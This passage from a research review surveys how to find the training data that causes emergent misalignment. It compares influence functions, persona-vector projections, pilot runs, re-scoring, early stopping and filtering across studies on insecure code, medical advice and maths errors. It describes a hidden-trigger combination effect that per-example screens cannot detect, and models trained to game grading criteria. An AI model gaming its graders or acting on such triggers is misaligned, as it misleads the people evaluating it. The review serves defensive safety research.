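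Nadaf then fine-tuned the model and measured the same preference for misaligned answers at six checkpoints, up to step 375. The first-step measurement predicted which groups of questions would show the largest shifts in this preference, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, and the relationship was as strong at step 20 as at the end. Nadaf says the measurement mostly predicts how easily any fine-tuning shifts the preference on each question. The judged answers did not show the expected difference between the datasets. The insecure runs gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and the educational runs 4.5–8.0%.

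This seems to be the closest published test to scoring a misalignment run at several checkpoints. But Nadaf computed the score once, for whole datasets, and tracked only the behaviour over time. Reddy and colleagues scored individual examples at two stages, with nothing in between. Their results could come from a gradual or a sudden change, and can't show whether the gradients changed before the onset of misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the onset came late in their insecure-code runs.

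### From influence to projection difference

Kowal and colleagues start with Concept Influence, an influence function with a persona vector as its query. They then ask what they have to leave out of the full calculation to get a measurement on the base model that takes little compute.

Let a(x) be the activations at one layer for a text x, and v the persona vector. The query f(x) = v · a(x) measures how strongly the trait is present on a test question x. A higher value means more of the trait, so the influence of training example z is

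−∇f(x) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

The simplification takes five steps:

1. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights (the Jacobian), and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, ∇f(x) = J(x)ᵀv and ∇ℓ(z) = J(z)ᵀg.
2. Replace the Hessian H with the identity matrix. The influence becomes −vᵀMg, where M = J(x)J(z)ᵀ.
3. Replace M with the identity matrix too, which leaves −v · g.
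4. Training pushes the activations in the direction −g. Approximate this direction by the difference between the activations on the training answer and on the model's own answer to the same prompt. The result is projection difference: v · [a(training answer) − a(own answer)].
5. For a still cheaper score, drop the model's own answer and keep v · a(training answer). Kowal and colleagues call this the vector filter.

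Dropping the Hessian is common, and it made little difference in Paulo and colleagues' bad-advice experiments. Step 3 is more drastic because it replaces M with the identity. M describes how a push on the activations for the training text carries over to the test question. Using the identity assumes that every push carries over completely, which removes the test question from the formula.

Predicting emergent misalignment requires predicting how far the training carries over to other questions. Suppose a piece of medical advice pushes the activations 1 unit along the "evil" vector and a wrong maths answer pushes them 2 units. If 80% of the first push carries over to questions about revenge, but only 10% of the second, their effects on those questions are 0.8 and 0.2 units. Projection difference would score them 1 and 2, ranking the maths answer higher even though it has the smaller effect.

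### Retraining on four datasets

Kowal and colleagues compared four methods of ranking training examples on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The four datasets contained extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Half of each dataset was benign. They fine-tuned with LoRA for one epoch, ranked the examples, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones and trained again. A language model scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy.

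Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait score in every setting. For evil behaviour in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The projection methods beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the training data is close to the test questions. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. Projection difference did better but was less reliable than the gradient methods.

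This is the pattern one would expect if step 3 causes the problem, but it did not hold in every case. On Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that used a persona vector, for both traits. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference beat influence functions on all four datasets and was the best method on two. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the base model was already somewhat sycophantic, so it helped to measure the difference from what the model would have said anyway.

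Insecure code was a poor test here because the full mixed dataset gave Qwen an evil score of only about 1 and did not make Llama misaligned. Training Qwen on only the most influential part gave a score about ten times higher. But half of the full dataset was secure code, so some of that increase may come from leaving out the secure half. The same doubt applies to the other three datasets. A method can do well in these tests by separating bad examples from good ones, even if it is poor at ranking the bad ones against each other.

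The team also tried real data, the English part of a collection of human-written assistant conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B, a pretrained-only model, on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter did best overall. Training on the 5% of conversations it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of only 0.8. This favours base-model measurements, although the evil scores were all very low, and the toxic conversations, about 2–3% of the data, were easier to find because they were openly toxic.

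### Which weights each method used

The appendices and formulas show that the four methods did not use the same model.

| Method | Query | Model measured | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | The most evil answers of the fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Persona vector | Fine-tuned | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | Persona vector | Base | 142 seconds |
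| Vector filter | Persona vector | Base | 57 seconds |

Both gradient methods used the fine-tuned model, and both activation methods used the base model. Projections could therefore have failed on the maths mistakes because of their approximations or because they used the base model. Running Concept Influence on the base model would help to distinguish these explanations. If it still worked on the maths data, the base model's weights would contain enough information, and the approximations would be the cause. Kowal and colleagues call for a more systematic comparison of base and fine-tuned models across all the methods.

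The three methods that share a persona vector almost always correlated more strongly with one another than the two projection methods did with influence functions. Concept Influence, one of the three, used gradients from the fine-tuned model. Its correlation with influence functions, which used the same fine-tuned weights, was only 0.37 to 0.45, except on medical advice, where the agreement was different. A shared query may therefore make two scores agree more even when they come from different stages. In Reddy and colleagues' results for Qwen, the choice of harmful answers also mattered more than the checkpoint.

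### A direct comparison on ordinary text

In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared scores from one gradient method before and after fine-tuning and checked both by retraining, but they did not study misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and scored the training data with TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection and corrects for curvature. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was 0.182 for scores computed before fine-tuning and 0.161 for scores computed afterwards. They also retrained on the 60% of examples that each score ranked highest. The two selections gave similar results, and both beat a random selection.

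For ordinary fine-tuning, the earlier score can be as good as the later one, though both correlations are low. The test text was also similar in kind to the training data, and nothing suggests that GPT-2 changed abruptly. Agreement may depend on how far apart the checkpoints are. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a contribution score that depends on a chosen reference checkpoint. Moving the reference from step 143,000 to step 140,000 hardly changed the ranking (correlation 0.997), but much earlier references gave markedly different rankings.

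### Separating and ranking

Across the two main studies, base-model scores separate bad data from good when the bad data resembles the behaviour in question, as medical advice does, but become weak or misleading when it does not, as with insecure code and maths mistakes. In those distant cases, scores from the fine-tuned model have usually worked better. The evidence does not show that fine-tuning creates the information that base-model scores miss, because the query, the familiarity of the examples or the approximations could account for much of the difference.

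The AUCs are almost no help in ranking the bad examples by the harm they do. If the scores are normally distributed, as before, raising every insecure example's score by about 1.8 standard deviations would raise Mistral's AUC from 0.431 to 0.865 without changing the order of the insecure examples. Mistral's two sets of scores could therefore rank those examples in the same order or in unrelated orders.

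Paulo and colleagues showed by retraining that a final-checkpoint score can rank bad advice usefully, but nobody has tested a base-model gradient score this way. A first step would be to compute the rank correlation between Mistral's two scores over the 6,000 insecure examples alone, which requires no further training. If it were near the 0.75 to 0.85 that Paulo and colleagues found between random seeds, the two stages would agree about as well as two runs do. If it were much lower, one could train one model on the examples that only the earlier score ranks highly and another on the examples that only the later score ranks highly, and see which became more misaligned.

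## What this means for screening data before training

A developer has to screen out bad examples before fine-tuning begins, when only base-model scores are available. But the best-supported gradient scores for emergent misalignment come from models that are already misaligned. A developer could use the base-model score despite what it misses, do a pilot run, use a model that someone else has misaligned, score the data again during training, or screen lightly and test the model as it trains. Nobody seems to have tried any of these from start to finish on emergent misalignment, so the evidence for each is partial.

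### Scoring on the base model

This screening needs the starting weights and a query, which can be a set of harmful answers from another model or a persona vector. It is practical even for large datasets. Reddy and colleagues computed gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 in 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, using a 0.6-billion-parameter model. For larger models, computing activations takes much less compute than computing full gradients. At the speeds Kowal and colleagues measured, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the vector filter and 13 days with influence functions, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian.

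The problem with screening on base-model scores is their low accuracy. Suppose a large dataset of ordinary code contains a few insecure examples, and the developer removes the 20% of the data with the highest scores. A random 20% would include about 20% of the insecure examples. If the scores are normally distributed, as before, a screen as accurate as Qwen's base-model scores would remove about 26% of them, and one as accurate as Mistral's would remove only 14%. A screen as accurate as Mistral's scores from after fine-tuning would remove 76%.

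Removing a quarter of the bad examples may have no effect if the data is as redundant as Paulo and colleagues' bad-advice data. The evidence for a base-model screen is stronger when the developer is worried about weakened refusals, as with SafeTulu, or when the bad data resembles the behaviour they want to prevent. For data like insecure code, the blind spots are large enough that the screen hardly works.

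### Running a pilot first

A pilot is a short training run on some of the data, whose checkpoints then supply the gradients for scoring all of it. The best-known recipe comes from Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, who wanted to find useful data, not harmful data. They had about 270,000 instruction examples and a few examples of a skill, such as answering questions in several languages. Their method has four steps:

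1. Train a LoRA on a random 5% of the data for four epochs, saving the weights and Adam's running averages after each epoch.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the update that Adam would make for every candidate example, and compress it to 8,192 numbers by random projection.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the examples of the skill at each checkpoint and compress it in the same way. A candidate's score is its cosine similarity to this gradient, weighted by the learning rate and added up over the checkpoints.
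4. Train the real model on the highest-scoring 5% of the data.

To screen data instead, a developer would use harmful answers in place of the examples of the skill, then discard the highest-scoring training examples and train on the rest.

Influence over a whole run depends on its checkpoints, which depend on the training data, but the developer needs the influence scores to choose that data. The pilot avoids this circularity. It also provides Adam's running averages, which don't exist until some training has happened. Xia and colleagues report that leaving out the pilot gave worse selections, and that training on the selected 5% often beat training on the full dataset. Researchers still use the recipe, as *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) does, but its use of Adam's statistics may need to change. *GIST*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that these statistics are a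 poor guide to how updates behave under LoRA, because using them this way treats the weights as independent of one another.

For emergent misalignment, the main difficulty is how short the pilot is. Four passes over 5% of the data equal a fifth of one epoch. Schreiber and Goldstein trained on 5,400 code examples in batches of 128, so a pilot on their data would last about 8 steps. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the last safe step was between steps 8 and 36. The pilot would therefore end before the onset or at about the same time, and its scores would probably miss what the base model's scores miss.

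The same recipe would be long enough to include the onset of misalignment on other data. Reckless medical advice misaligned most of their models within a few steps, and Paulo and colleagues misaligned a model completely with 5% of their bad advice. In Park, Chauhan and Liu's runs, a 50-step pilot would have included the onset on medical data but covered less than a third of the steps before the onset on maths. All these runs used only bad data. The onset would probably come later if the bad examples were a small part of a large dataset.

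A developer could continue the pilot until the model misbehaves, then use its harmful answers as the query. But if the model never misbehaves, the developer can't tell whether the data is harmless or the pilot was too short. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a way to prevent emergent misalignment by penalising certain internal features during fine-tuning. This worked for one epoch, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued. Results might differ in a pilot without this penalty, but good behaviour after a short run is weak evidence about a longer one.

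A pilot as long as the planned run would be more convincing, but it at least doubles the compute needed for training. That is acceptable for a LoRA run of a few hundred steps, but much less so for a large post-training run. A smaller model would reduce the compute for the pilot, and Xia and colleagues found that small models can select useful data for larger ones, but a small model may not become misaligned at all. Across the 13 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, misalignment increased with size (a correlation of 0.67), and the only open models that became misaligned with both seeds were two with more than 200 billion parameters. Other researchers have used the same data to misalign models with 24 and 32 billion parameters, so there is no fixed size threshold.

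### Borrowing a misaligned model

A developer could skip the pilot by scoring the new data on a model that is already misaligned, such as the version of Qwen that Betley and colleagues released. This requires no training, but the scoring takes more compute than SimpleLoRIF's hour suggests, because the public insecure-code models are about 40 to 50 times the size of the model that Reddy and colleagues used.

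Paulo and colleagues found that scores from one model were useful in retraining another, though usually less useful than the second model's own scores. But in those tests, the model that produced the scores had already been fine-tuned on the examples it scored. A developer screening a new dataset would be using a model misaligned by other data, and it isn't known how well a model misaligned by insecure code, for example, can identify harmful legal advice.

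If the model used to score the data is too misaligned, mildly bad advice could also get low scores and stay in the dataset, even though it would misalign a clean model. The choice of harmful answers used as the query matters too. With Mistral's harmful answers, a screen based on the misaligned Qwen would have removed mostly secure code.

A developer can check for such failures by planting known bad examples from several domains in the new dataset and seeing where they rank. Using several lenders would also help if they fail on different examples, but removing everything that any of them ranks highly would discard more good data.

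### Scoring again during training

A developer could pause training at intervals, score the unused data on the current weights and remove the worst-scoring examples, rather than predict how the gradients will change. This addresses the circularity in *LESS* more directly than a pilot does, because the scores always come from the actual training run.

Scoring an example takes a forward and a backward pass, about as much computation as training on it. If the developer divides an epoch into ten equal parts and scores all the unused data before each one, the total is 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 tenths of the dataset, equivalent to 5.5 extra epochs. Computing gradients for only the last four blocks, as Reddy and colleagues do, would avoid most of the backward pass, which normally takes about twice as long as the forward pass. This would reduce the extra computation to roughly two epochs.

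Screening during only part of training has not been tested directly on emergent misalignment. The nearest evidence is Wang and colleagues' pretraining experiment, where selecting batches during less than half of the run helped about as much as selecting them throughout. That experiment aimed to improve learning, and its query didn't depend on behaviour the model had yet to show. In emergent misalignment, the model won't produce harmful answers of its own until it is misaligned, so early scores still need a query from another source.

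Re-scoring may also come too late. Lee and colleagues found that induction heads began to form slightly before the influence rose. If misalignment works the same way, the scores would become informative only after the change had started. How much this matters depends on when the change starts. DeepSeek-V3.1 was last safe a fifth of the way through its run, so most of the data could still be filtered. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was last safe at step 36 of about 40, when almost no data was left to remove and stopping the run would have been simpler.

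### Screening lightly and stopping early

The last approach screens out the most suspicious examples and then relies on testing the model at each checkpoint. The screen should be light because heavy filtering can remove data that supports safety, as it seems to have done with Tulu 3.

Running Schreiber and Goldstein's sentence test at eight checkpoints takes 5,760 short completions and a judge to score them, which is little compute compared with training. On insecure code, stopping at the last safe checkpoint kept most of the coding skill. On medical advice, misalignment appeared so early that no safe checkpoint kept 90% of what the model was learning. Early stopping and base-model screening are worth combining, because early stopping works better on insecure code, where base-model scores do badly, and screening should do better on medical advice.

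Schreiber and Goldstein identified safe checkpoints by comparing them with a copy of the model trained on secure code. A developer who doesn't know which examples are bad can't train such a copy. The developer could instead compare each checkpoint with the starting model, but ordinary fine-tuning also makes models somewhat less aligned, so the developer would have to decide how large a drop in alignment to tolerate.

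One test isn't enough, either. The model got worse on the alignment test or TruthfulQA in 15 of the code runs, but it got worse on both in only five of them. Ordinary prompts can also miss changes, as they did with the early-stopped Qwen3-235B.

Some companies fine-tune models through a service that doesn't provide checkpoints. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the coding performance. They tried only one lower rate, so another might work better.

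This combination is probably the best default currently available to a developer who can test checkpoints. Its main advantage is that the developer may notice a failure of the screen before releasing the model.

### Does removing data remove the behaviour?

All of these approaches except early stopping assume removing the right examples will prevent the behaviour. In the 2026 Alignment Forum post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found that it often doesn't. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and looked at seven behaviours that appeared or became stronger, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users their feelings are valid. They scored the data with a content judge, a probe (a classifier trained on activations), other activation methods and EK-FAC, removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% of examples,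 and retrained.

For most behaviours, no method did better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings", yet removing the top-ranked 10% of examples didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Removing all bold formatting from the training data didn't reduce how many answers used bold. The exception was refusal, which both the judge and the probe could reduce.

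The likely reason is that the rest of the data was enough to bring out the same behaviours. Training only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems also produced most of them. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned an assistant persona with these habits, and that almost any assistant-like data brought it out. Removing the bad data can work for emergent misalignment, even though many researchers think it also involves an existing persona, because ordinary data doesn't bring out the malicious persona.

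Rosser and Lee confirmed this in a separate test. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, removed half of the mixture using each method, and retrained.

| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
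| Content judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The content judge did best, and it is also better suited to screening data before training because it needs only the text, not the base model or the fine-tuned model. The activation-shift method needs a finished run because it compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning.

But this was an easy test for a judge. Nearly all the bad examples were about money, while the ordinary conversations covered many topics, so a simple topic classifier might have done nearly as well. A judge would have more trouble telling code with subtle security flaws from similar secure code. It would also have to identify security flaws as something to check for.

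EK-FAC's poor result is harder to explain. With 800 answers per model, its advantage over random removal is about the size of the sampling error. Yet EK-FAC separated good from bad advice well in tests by Paulo and colleagues, perhaps partly because their query contrasted aligned with misaligned answers. Counting the bad examples removed also isn't enough to judge a method, since the activation-shift method in the table removed fewer of them than EK-FAC but halved the misalignment rate.

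Results are more encouraging for harms that are closer to the training data. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, hid 97 unsafe examples from one source, or 65 from another, among more than 41,000 harmless ones, or about 0.2% of the data. In their method, DABUF, a safety classifier picks out fewer than 200 suspicious training examples and people check them by hand. DABUF then looks for other training examples whose gradients are similar to those of the confirmed ones. It uses the confirmed examples as the query rather than the model's own long answers, because most of the words in a harmful answer are harmless and obscure the harmful ones.

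Pan and colleagues' method found unsafe examples better than the classifiers alone, by up to 7.5% on a measure that combines precision and recall, and retraining on the filtered data gave safer models. These results suggest that gradient scores can find rare bad examples if the query is good enough. But the method needs some bad examples that a classifier can recognise. For insecure code, it could start from a security scanner's findings and look for similar code. Because it searches for examples similar to known bad ones, it would not help against a kind of data that nobody yet suspects.

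*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, Goodfire, 2026) studied OLMo 2 7B before and after preference training on real data with nothing planted in it. The data contained about 378,000 pairs of answers, and the training taught the model to favour the accepted answer in each pair over the rejected one. Afterwards, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

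They took 150 of these requests and calculated the average difference between the activations for the new harmful answer and those for the old refusal. They then scored each training pair by comparing this average with the difference between the activations for its accepted and rejected answers. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%, while swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced them by 78%. Many of the pairs seem to have been labelled the wrong way round.

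All the activations came from the model before preference training, and only the harmful answers came from the finished model. At least for this behaviour, the starting weights were good enough with the right query. Xiao and Aranguri also adapted *LESS* to preference data, keeping its usual pilot on 5% of the data. The adapted *LESS* reduced harmful answers less than their own method when they removed 30,000 pairs, but more when they removed the smallest number. Their method took 12 GPU-hours and the adapted *LESS* took 128, while the content judge cost $500. The 12 hours don't include the finished training run that supplied the harmful answers.

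Like the SafeTulu result, this one concerns compliance with harmful requests, and the highest-scoring pairs openly rewarded compliance. Nobody has shown that the same method would connect insecure code to malicious advice. Still, the result suggests a small experiment in which the insecure-code data is scored on the base model, using activation differences taken from a misaligned model's answers, before retraining.

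### Harmless alone, harmful together

Even a perfect score for each example could miss some dangers, because examples that do nothing alone can do harm in combination. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

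They found a similar effect with misalignment. In the bad examples, a system prompt told a model to game the criteria for grading its work, and the model did so. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers under that prompt at most 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training set was the model's own good answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the bad examples' prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the normal one.

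Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the bad data, the task and the trigger (such as the name Michael) always appear together, so training can attribute the behaviour to either, and it favours the task. Clean examples of the same task rule that out, which leaves the trigger. The model predicts that the strength of the behaviour on prompts with the trigger will be

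L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q n꜀)),

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of bad and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the bad one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 bad examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples with q = 1 raises it to 0.76.

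No base-model score of single examples can detect this interaction, which appears only once the weights have changed. The score S(z) depends only on the starting weights, the query and the example itself, so adding clean data doesn't change the score of any bad example. A pilot could detect the interaction, but only if it included enough of both kinds of data. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen needed about 500 German ones to learn the behaviour, and a random 5% of the full mixture would contain only about 250. The developer would also have to test the pilot with the trigger in the prompt.

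### What a developer can claim after a clean screen

Suppose a developer scores a dataset on the base model and removes every example that scores above some threshold. The developer can then say that, at the starting weights, no remaining example strongly pushes the model towards the particular harmful answers in the query. If they planted known bad examples beforehand, they can also report what share the screen caught. That share is a fair estimate of the catch rate for similar bad examples on the same model, but not for other kinds.

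If the developer also retrained on the filtered data and measured less misalignment than after removing data at random, they can make the stronger claim that the screen reduced misalignment for that model, dataset and set of tests. A longer run, a larger model or a new source of data would need a new check.

The developer can't claim from low scores that the dataset is safe to train on. An example may score low because it is harmless, or because its effect depends on changes the model has yet to go through. On Mistral before fine-tuning, the insecure-code examples tended to score slightly lower than the secure ones, so a dataset known to misalign the model would have looked safer than its harmless counterpart.
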